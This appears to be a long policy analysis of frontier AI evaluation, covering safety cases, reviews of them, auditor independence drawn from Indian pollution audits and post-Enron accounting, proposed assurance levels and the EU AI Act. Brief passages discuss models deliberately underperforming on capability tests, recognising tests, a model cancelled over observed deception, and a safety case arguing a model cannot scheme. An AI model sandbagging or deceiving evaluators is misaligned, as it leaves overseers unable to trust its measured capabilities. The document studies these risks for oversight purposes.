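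The exam is more useful for finding where models perform worst. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. A company could therefore keep a model away from tasks such as reading dials or medical images until it improves, much as Waymo limits where its cars may drive. Evaluators could also report results from repeated trials and varied wording, and show the worst category's result next to the average, though this would take more computing time.

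Tests for dangerous capabilities need to measure the most a model can do. An attacker who wants a working cyberweapon can make a hundred attempts and use the one that succeeds, so an average score would make the model look too safe. METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low relies heavily on evidence about these upper limits. If the July models could do more than anyone got them to do, perhaps because they deliberately underperformed, the strongest reason for calling the risk low would be weaker than it looked.

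Tests are therefore much better evidence for stopping a model than for releasing it. OpenAI only had to observe enough deception in GPT-6.1 Astra to know that the model had a problem. To clear GPT-6.2 Astra to the standard expected of a safety-critical system, OpenAI would have needed good reason to believe that serious deception was rare in situations it had not tested, including those in which the model did not suspect a test.

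## Safety cases written for frontier AI models

A good test result justifies releasing a model only if someone can explain why it should hold outside the test. Nuclear operators put that explanation in a safety case, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have tried to do the same for frontier models.

### From proposals to published cases

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser had judged it safe. Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched an incapability argument for a widely released model in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They listed dangerous capabilities and asked for evidence that the model had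 none of them. They did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for the models of the time.

Developers have since published little that resembles a complete safety case. Anthropic's risk reports come close in structure. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. OpenAI has so far published guidelines. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues, but acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

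### An argument that a model cannot help with a cyberattack

The most detailed early example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model gives attackers no serious help. The researchers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each. At every step they note what else has to be true and what could defeat the argument.

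The developer first separates known kinds of attack from new ones. For the known kinds, it lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and begins with the easiest, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. One branch of the tree looks like this:

| Level | Claim | What else must be true | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The developer will notice and stop new kinds of attack | New attacks may do harm before anyone reacts |
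| Known attacks | The model does not enable any listed attack | The list includes the easiest serious attacks | Governments keep some methods secret |
| One attack | The model cannot raise a non-expert to a cybersecurity apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The test exercises are good stand-ins for the real task | Commercial pressure may favor exercises the model does badly on |
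| Exercises | With the model's help, a non-expert still scores below an apprentice | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better data or tools, or the model may underperform on purpose |
| Evidence | Scores, records of individual runs and an independent review | | |

The argument depends most on the move from a real attack to a set of exercises, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution. In each exercise, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can score the result. Suppose that, using only internet searches, non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%, and that non-experts with the model solve 15%. This would show that the model gives non-experts little help with the exercises. To conclude the same about a real attack, the developer also has to show that the exercises resemble one closely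 enough. The developer should also test the model as an independent agent, since an attacker might build an agent that does better than a person typing questions.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, though they expect developers to be more confident in some than in others. Even modest doubts add up. Suppose the conclusion needs four assumptions: that the list of attacks is complete, the exercises are realistic, the pass mark is right and the testers drew out the model's full ability. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is

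0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

The other 34% is the chance that the argument fails, which is not the same as the chance that the model is dangerous.

Incapability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model, so it could not honestly have argued that the model lacked them. A developer in that position must rely on safeguards or on the model's good behavior, and both are harder to establish. Goemans and colleagues chose incapability because it was the simplest and best understood argument. In 2024 they also thought models were very unlikely to be able to fail a test deliberately, but that assumption is harder to defend now that models often recognize tests.

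### An outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in a real safety case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the case, with little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's demanding method for building and reviewing safety cases. It requires the narrower claims to together logically imply the broader one, so the safety case's author must fill any gap with a further claim and defend it. The author must also record every credible doubt, called a defeater, and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

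Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 also examine how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim, by asking how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Suppose an incapable model would fail a set of tests 95% of the time, and a capable one 60% of the time because the tests are narrow. A reviewer who started with even odds should then be only about 61% confident that a model that fails is incapable. Barrett's team thought such numbers too subjective to publish for DeepMind's case and gave verbal ratings instead. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the kinds of task DeepMind tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use.

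Some of the gaps were more basic. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It published no hazard analysis alongside the case.

The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's reasoning that, because ordinary workplace oversight stops nearly all people from causing severe harm, a misaligned model would need exceptional skill at avoiding notice to cause it. They cited two failures in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty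 code.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, and a model that intended harm might still have to conceal it. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single change approved under ordinary oversight can be enough to cause severe harm. DeepMind had also offered little evidence for its premise beyond an analogy with human employees.

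The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which DeepMind may never have meant it to meet. They praised it as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Arguing for safety after the fact

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such gaps to how AI researchers have adopted the method. They object mainly that developers build a model first and then look for reasons to call it safe. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it confirm only part of that. In most frontier AI safety cases, developers argue that testers found nothing dangerous enough to prevent release. They seldom explain which choices about data, training or design made the danger less likely.

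Another objection is that the hazard analysis is thin. Clymer and colleagues limited their analysis to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues consider a model with a badly specified goal. The flaw is a potential source of harm from the start, but under this limit it might not count as a hazard until someone could foresee losses on that scale. Engineers would normally list the flaw first and then estimate how bad its effects could be.

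They also found that the cyberattack template supports one of its claims with evidence but no argument. To support the claim that new kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk, Goemans and colleagues list evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Having an emergency plan shows that the company has considered emergencies, but not that the risk is acceptable. The missing argument might be that monitoring would detect a new attack within a day, that the company could switch the model off within an hour, and that serious harm would take longer than both steps combined. Someone could then challenge each figure. Goemans and colleagues noted that harm might come too fast and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, but they resolved neither doubt.

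If AI companies write safety cases without the hazard analysis and design work that other industries do, the result could be what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety" in the Nimrod case. Leaving out that work would also weaken the original reason for adopting safety cases, which was that other industries use them. Those industries' experience would then be little evidence of whether the method will work for AI.

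Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers development, release and later monitoring. To reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer would first reduce the relevant material in the training data, then train the model to refuse, then add further safeguards. The developer would also record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. Because the evidence comes from published research on such techniques rather than from a particular model, the sketch shows how to organize a safety case but does not establish that any model is safe.

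OpenAI's September guidelines apply before release, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. Bu Shuqing (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation should cover the training, the isolation of the systems it runs on, and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

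The dissenting report is a good safeguard against authors who look only for reassuring evidence. The vetoes are weaker than they sound because everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. The guidelines also do not show how often anyone will use a veto when a large training run is at stake.

### Eight steps and where they break down

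Bloomfield and Rushby describe critical-systems engineering in eight steps, and the safety case is only the last. The table applies these steps to an autopilot that holds an airplane's altitude and to a general-purpose model.

| Step | Autopilot | Main obstacle for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The airplane, weather, sensors and trained pilots | Use unknown |
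| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | Use unknown |
| 3. Analyze the hazards | The nose might drop without a command | Use unknown |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Use unknown |
| 5. Validate those requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard | Use unknown |
| 6. Specify how the system works | The logic that turns sensor readings into control movements | Mechanism not understood |
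| 7. Build it and verify it | Review and test the code against the specification and safety requirements | Mechanism not understood |
| 8. Write the safety case | Show that the earlier work justifies flying | Depends on all the earlier steps |

The first five steps are difficult because hazards depend on where and how people use a system. A wrong answer about drug doses is harmless in a novel but dangerous in a hospital, and the model's developer cannot foresee every setting. Companies usually respond by testing for the worst uses they can think of, such as help with weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has explained how companies chose those uses, and that a minor fault may become intolerable when millions of people encounter it. They recommend also examining a range of representative uses.

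Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for a different reason, even when the use is known. Engineers normally verify a system by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Nobody understands a large trained model that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby say outside tests such as red-teaming "deliver very low confidence".

A company can largely solve the problem of not knowing how its model will be used by restricting what the model is used for. If a model only summarizes a hospital's patient records, the company could list the hazards and write requirements, such as that a summary must never leave out an allergy. This would be worthwhile even if how the model works remained poorly understood, because the fatal failures of modern aircraft began in the first five steps.

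*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) suggests that this earlier work is feasible. Aviation, rail and defense already use STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map which people and programs control what, and ask how each control action could become unsafe. For example, a company might fail to suspend a dangerous customer's account, suspend the wrong one, act too late, or restore access too soon.

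Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss. Frontier AI companies have mostly described identifying hazards through expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. STPA also need not take much staff time. In an earlier pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius analyzed one defined use of a model inside a company, so the study supports hazard analysis for known uses but does not solve the problem of unknown ones.

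### Guards around a component nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for the steps that fail because nobody understands the mechanism. A guard checks the model's output while the model runs and blocks anything unsafe, much like the simple monitors that Adelard proposed for nuclear plants. Guards work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Reactor safety systems already work this way, measuring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modeling everything in the core.

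A company that uses an AI agent to pay invoices could have a short conventional program approve each payment only if the supplier is on a list, the amount matches an order and the day's total stays below a limit. Engineers could specify and verify that program by ordinary methods. If the agent has no other way to move money, the company could then show that the daily loss cannot exceed the limit, whatever the agent does.

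A program like that cannot judge medical advice. A developer could use another learned model instead, but it would have the same weakness as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby are even more skeptical of companies that respond to a danger by further training the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also consider adding a second, independently developed system and comparing the outputs of the two. The combination is probably safer, but nobody can say by how much.

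The companies that build products on a model mostly have to provide the guards, since they know what the model will be used for, but they need information from its developer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fictional robot maker that wants a frontier model to write some of its code. The robot maker would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but frontier developers do not currently offer one. Railway suppliers already write such documents for reusable equipment, called generic product safety cases. An AI developer could start with a modest version that lists the tested uses, the known failures and the conditions under which its evidence no longer applies.

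### Whether a weak case is better than none

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should put most of this effort into reports that collect the available evidence about catastrophic risk. The reports would include incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and places where the evidence is too thin to rule out a danger. They would not have to include an estimate of the overall risk. Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe. He also expects that a company unable to make a good case would carry on anyway.

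Greenblatt himself presents the main counterargument. Evidence about new dangers is scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it, so the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence is a reason to stop if a company must show that its model is safe, but a reason to continue if critics must show that the model is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden, but he expects them to write poor safety cases and doubts that exposing a poor case would lead to strong action. He would let a company include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticize.

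Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, and that a proper one gathers evidence of risk throughout development. They are right about good practice, but Greenblatt's prediction is about companies that don't need anyone's permission to proceed. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, writes its safety case for a regulator that can keep the reactor shut down. Where no regulator has that power, the reports Greenblatt proposes are probably a better use of researchers' time, because they are more likely to contain bad news. If a government gained the power to refuse permission, the case for putting the burden on developers would be much stronger.

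Goemans and colleagues argue that even imperfect safety cases are useful because they make reasoning explicit and show exactly where people disagree. When Barrett's team reviewed DeepMind's case, for example, they could challenge the premise about workplace oversight because DeepMind had written it down. If DeepMind had published only test scores, readers would have had to guess that it was relying on that premise.

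Readers can find the assumptions in a written safety case only if they understand it, and such understanding may become less common. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that people now write and review these documents under greater time pressure, and that AI tools can produce a coherent argument that nobody has thought through. They propose that whoever approves a release should also show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it. For example, an assessor might ask how the conclusion would change if one group of tests turned out to be invalid. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of understanding for the robot maker's decision, but have not yet tried them on anyone who makes such decisions.

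## Choosing, paying and accrediting auditors

An assessor who understands a safety case may still judge it leniently if the company that wrote it chose and pays the assessor. The best experimental evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit a plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Originally, each plant chose and paid its auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

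*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial from 2009 on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

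- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Late in the trial, the researchers also rechecked some plants still audited under the old arrangement. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to make such false reports. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under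 the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from selecting more honest firms.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports that pollution fell too, by 28%. That figure is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's records suggest this was because it usually cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did either for small violations. Honest audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

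### What carries over to AI

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize that step. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effect might fade if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with auditors.

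The recheck is the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer can sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. A second auditor can recheck some claims about AI in a similar way, such as whether a company ran a test as it described, or whether the model that auditors examined is the one customers use. But a second measurement can't check a claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. An overseer could give the same evidence to another team, but paying the first team for agreeing with the second would reward auditors for guessing the common opinion.

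Randomly assigning auditors and paying them centrally doesn't require a correct answer to check their reports against. It might be even more useful for vague judgments, because nobody can later prove that a lenient opinion was dishonest. But the trial did not test that, so the evidence for AI is indirect.

Frontier AI also involves far fewer audits. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who falsified ten readings had a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an auditor who completed three large AI audits a year, all of them dishonest, would have only a 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% chance. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore have to re-examine part of almost every audit. It would also need to assign auditors for longer periods. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's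 business, as an auditor surely must at an AI company with thousands of staff.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Reforms to American financial auditing left companies paying their own auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so losing the client would have been expensive.

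In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. The act also put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and designing financial software.

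In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand over after five years, but the audit firm can stay for decades. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The European Union has generally required companies to change firms every ten years since 2016. Rotation on its own is probably a weak safeguard. Gujarat's original rules made plants change auditors after three years, but the plants still chose and paid the next one.

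The PCAOB has at least made poor auditing visible. It found that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct, and inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, but these figures are high for a profession that had been under supervision for two decades. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can concentrate on procedure and miss problems in the company as a whole.

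The bodies that oversee auditors are themselves vulnerable to leaks and political opposition. The audit firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, who helped it obtain secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG then improved its records of some of those audits. It paid $50 million in a 2019 settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not become law.

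The PCAOB has nevertheless become the usual model for AI. *Financial Assurance*, by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, lists similar oversight boards among ideas from public comments. Farley and Lansang (2025) also use financial auditing to argue for mandatory AI audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight.

### Four levels of assurance

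In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels. A level describes how confident people can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is. A level 4 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost and readiness figures below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost | Ready |
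|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Months or longer | Some of the model's internals; safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
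| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

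At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice because very few evaluators had seen any non-public information by the end of 2025. They counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. Since October 2026, METR's team inside Anthropic has exceeded level 1, judged by access alone. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 to be the minimum for all frontier AI and the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon.

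Levels 3 and 4 are much harder because the auditor has to rule out deception, which means finding out what the company has left out. An auditor can check every document it receives and still miss a model that nobody mentioned. One partial solution is compute accounting, in which auditors track what a company's chips are doing and look for time that no declared project explains. This has to be very precise. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and auditors can account for 98% of their time over a year. The remaining 2% comes to

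100,000 × 0.02 × 365 = 730,000 chip-days,

or about 8,000 chips running for three months. A company could train a substantial model with that.

Giving auditors deeper access also increases what thieves could steal. Researchers have tried secure computing environments in which an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights and the company can't see the tests, but so far only with small systems not in commercial use. The 2027 dates in the table assume large investments starting soon, so they are closer to the hopes of the proposal's supporters than to a forecast of when these audits will be available.

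### Accreditation and payment

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program with a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing and ethics, plus specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. Unaccredited experts could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw accreditation. Governments would approve its standards, and several governments might appoint its board so that no one government controls it. The nonprofit could test an audit's quality by having another auditor repeat it with the same access, which is the closest equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat.

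They say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They explicitly require the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3. They list insurers, regulators, large customers and an industry levy as possible sources but recommend none of them. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

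Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But their losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion, the insurer pays the same whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay for an auditor who concentrates on the larger accident. Insurance seems better suited to ordinary commercial harm than to catastrophes.

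### A clearinghouse between developer and auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from participating AI companies and assign auditors to audits. As in the Gujarat trial, the company being audited would no longer choose its auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
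|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper |
| Gujarat trial | Random draw | Central fund | Independent engineers |
| American financial audit | The company's independent directors | The company | PCAOB |
| Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, with standard contract terms to discourage shopping around | Undecided, but not the audited company at level 3 | A new body like the PCAOB |
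| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Participating companies, through a common fee | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |

A large weakness of the clearinghouse is that joining would be voluntary, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. A voluntary scheme might still work if large customers or government buyers insisted on it.

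The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. That argument also counts against a federal clearinghouse, since officials could steer a difficult company toward a friendly auditor, or a company they disliked toward a hostile one. Gujarat reduced this risk in 2015 when it extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software assigns the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits whom. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead suggests a pooled fund, managed independently of government, with entry rules for assessors.

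Evaluators have asked for less. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluation organizations working inside frontier companies should not belong to those companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Companies could accept these conditions now and still choose their evaluators.

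### The shortage of evaluators

Choosing auditors at random requires a pool of qualified people, and that pool is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimated that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff, while Britain's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff.

METR has six people inside Anthropic. Two independent teams of that size at each of ten companies would take 120 people, and a level 3 audit would need many more, including specialists in weapons and computer security. A draw might have only one or two candidates in some of these specialties. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. If they all required thorough audits at once, auditors would either turn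 work away or do it badly.

The obvious candidates for auditing jobs already work for AI companies, which can offer salaries and shares that nonprofits and governments can't match. Brundage and colleagues favor a PCAOB-style body partly because it could pay more than the civil service. They also propose training academic researchers, who have many of the technical skills and may welcome the income. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* had already recommended investment in training students as auditors.

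Stricter independence rules make the shortage worse because many experts own shares in a frontier company, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Former employees could work on narrow technical questions without a long waiting period. These compromises are reasonable for now, though some conflicts of interest would remain.

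A common limit on auditors' dependence on a single client would be harder to meet. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers, and earns the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. It would probably have to take on other work or accept a looser limit.

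Auditors may also avoid the most dangerous models because a company could sue them over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting auditors who work in good faith and to accepted standards, as long as somebody remains liable for the harm a model causes.

### Funders, friends and competitors

Funding from outside the industry also creates conflicts of interest. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably carry out the audits it recommends. Their experience is a good reason to listen to them, but they shouldn't be the only people deciding who qualifies as an auditor.

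Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported research on catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could make an evaluator too quick to find danger, while hope of future access could make it too lenient with a developer. There is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. Disclosure helps readers judge them, but using evaluators with different funders and professional backgrounds would help more.

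Commercial audit firms also want rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House Accord, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the auditors under the Accord. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, and established firms can profit from rules that keep out newcomers. But Gujarat's prices support the complaint about undercutting, since an auditor who took every measurement could not compete on price with one who made up the numbers.

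### Nothing agreed to audit against

Even well-paid, independent auditors need a standard. The Gujarat auditors could check a plant's smoke against a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter. Financial auditors had detailed accounting rules long before the PCAOB existed. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough for an audit, and noted that laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as an evaluator's independence and access, but an evaluator could follow it without knowing how much risk is too much.

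Auditors can instead judge a company against its own policy, but then a company that promises little passes more easily than one with strict commitments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. That would be a real danger if a clean audit protected a company from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues say that granting broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

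Some auditing can start before anyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable. Many auditors already have experience with established computer security standards, though those standards don't fully cover threats specific to AI. Auditors can also check whether a company ran the tests in its system card, followed its release procedure and recorded its incidents. These checks would be good first cases for random assignment of auditors and unannounced rechecks, because a second auditor could usually tell whether the first was right.

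## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to put a standard for AI safety into law. It entered into force in August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, mostly to simplify and postpone its duties. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The amount of outside checking a product gets depends on where it is used.

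| Example | Who produces the evidence | Who must check it before use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector on a mainline train | The supplier and the railway company | An independent assessor and the safety authority, under railway law | The railway safety authority |
| Tool that protects a power grid | Its provider | The provider itself | A national authority |
| Frontier model | Its developer, usually with some outside evaluators | Nobody outside the company has to approve it | The European Commission |

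### A train that looks for obstacles

A camera system that recognizes people on the track and stops a driverless train is high-risk under the Act, because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment. But the Act exempts such systems in trains, aircraft and road vehicles from nearly all its other rules. The camera system instead needs approval under railway law, which involves an independent safety assessor, and the authorities that already approve aircraft and cars continue to do so.

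The Act's requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They apply to trains only indirectly, because the Commission has to take them into account when it next writes detailed railway rules. This duty is weaker than the one for machinery, which the 2026 amendments also moved to sector law. The Commission must ensure that the AI requirements "are reflected" in the machinery rules by August 2028.

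Leaving trains to railway law is sensible, since a railway assessor understands braking distances and an AI regulator probably doesn't. It also leaves in place the railway software standard's advice against machine learning. The European railway directive excludes metros, so the same detector on a driverless metro falls mainly under national law.

### A tool that protects the power grid

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that watches a regional power grid and disconnects lines before they overload and start a fire. The Act lists safety components as high-risk when they are used to supply electricity, gas, heating or water, or to manage road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Sector law doesn't displace the Act here, so the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements.

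The provider also decides whether it has met them. Under the internal control procedure, it checks its quality management system against the Act and its technical documentation against the requirements. It then confirms that its design process and monitoring plans for the tool match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and registers the tool with a national authority. No outside body has to examine the evidence before the tool goes into service, although energy law still makes the grid operator responsible for running the network safely.

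The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider state that level, but it sets no number, so the provider has a lot of discretion. If the grid has 50 dangerous overloads a year and the tool catches 99% of them, it will miss about one every two years, and the provider judges whether that is good enough. A national authority could disagree later, possibly after the tool has been running a grid for some time. It could then order the tool off the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

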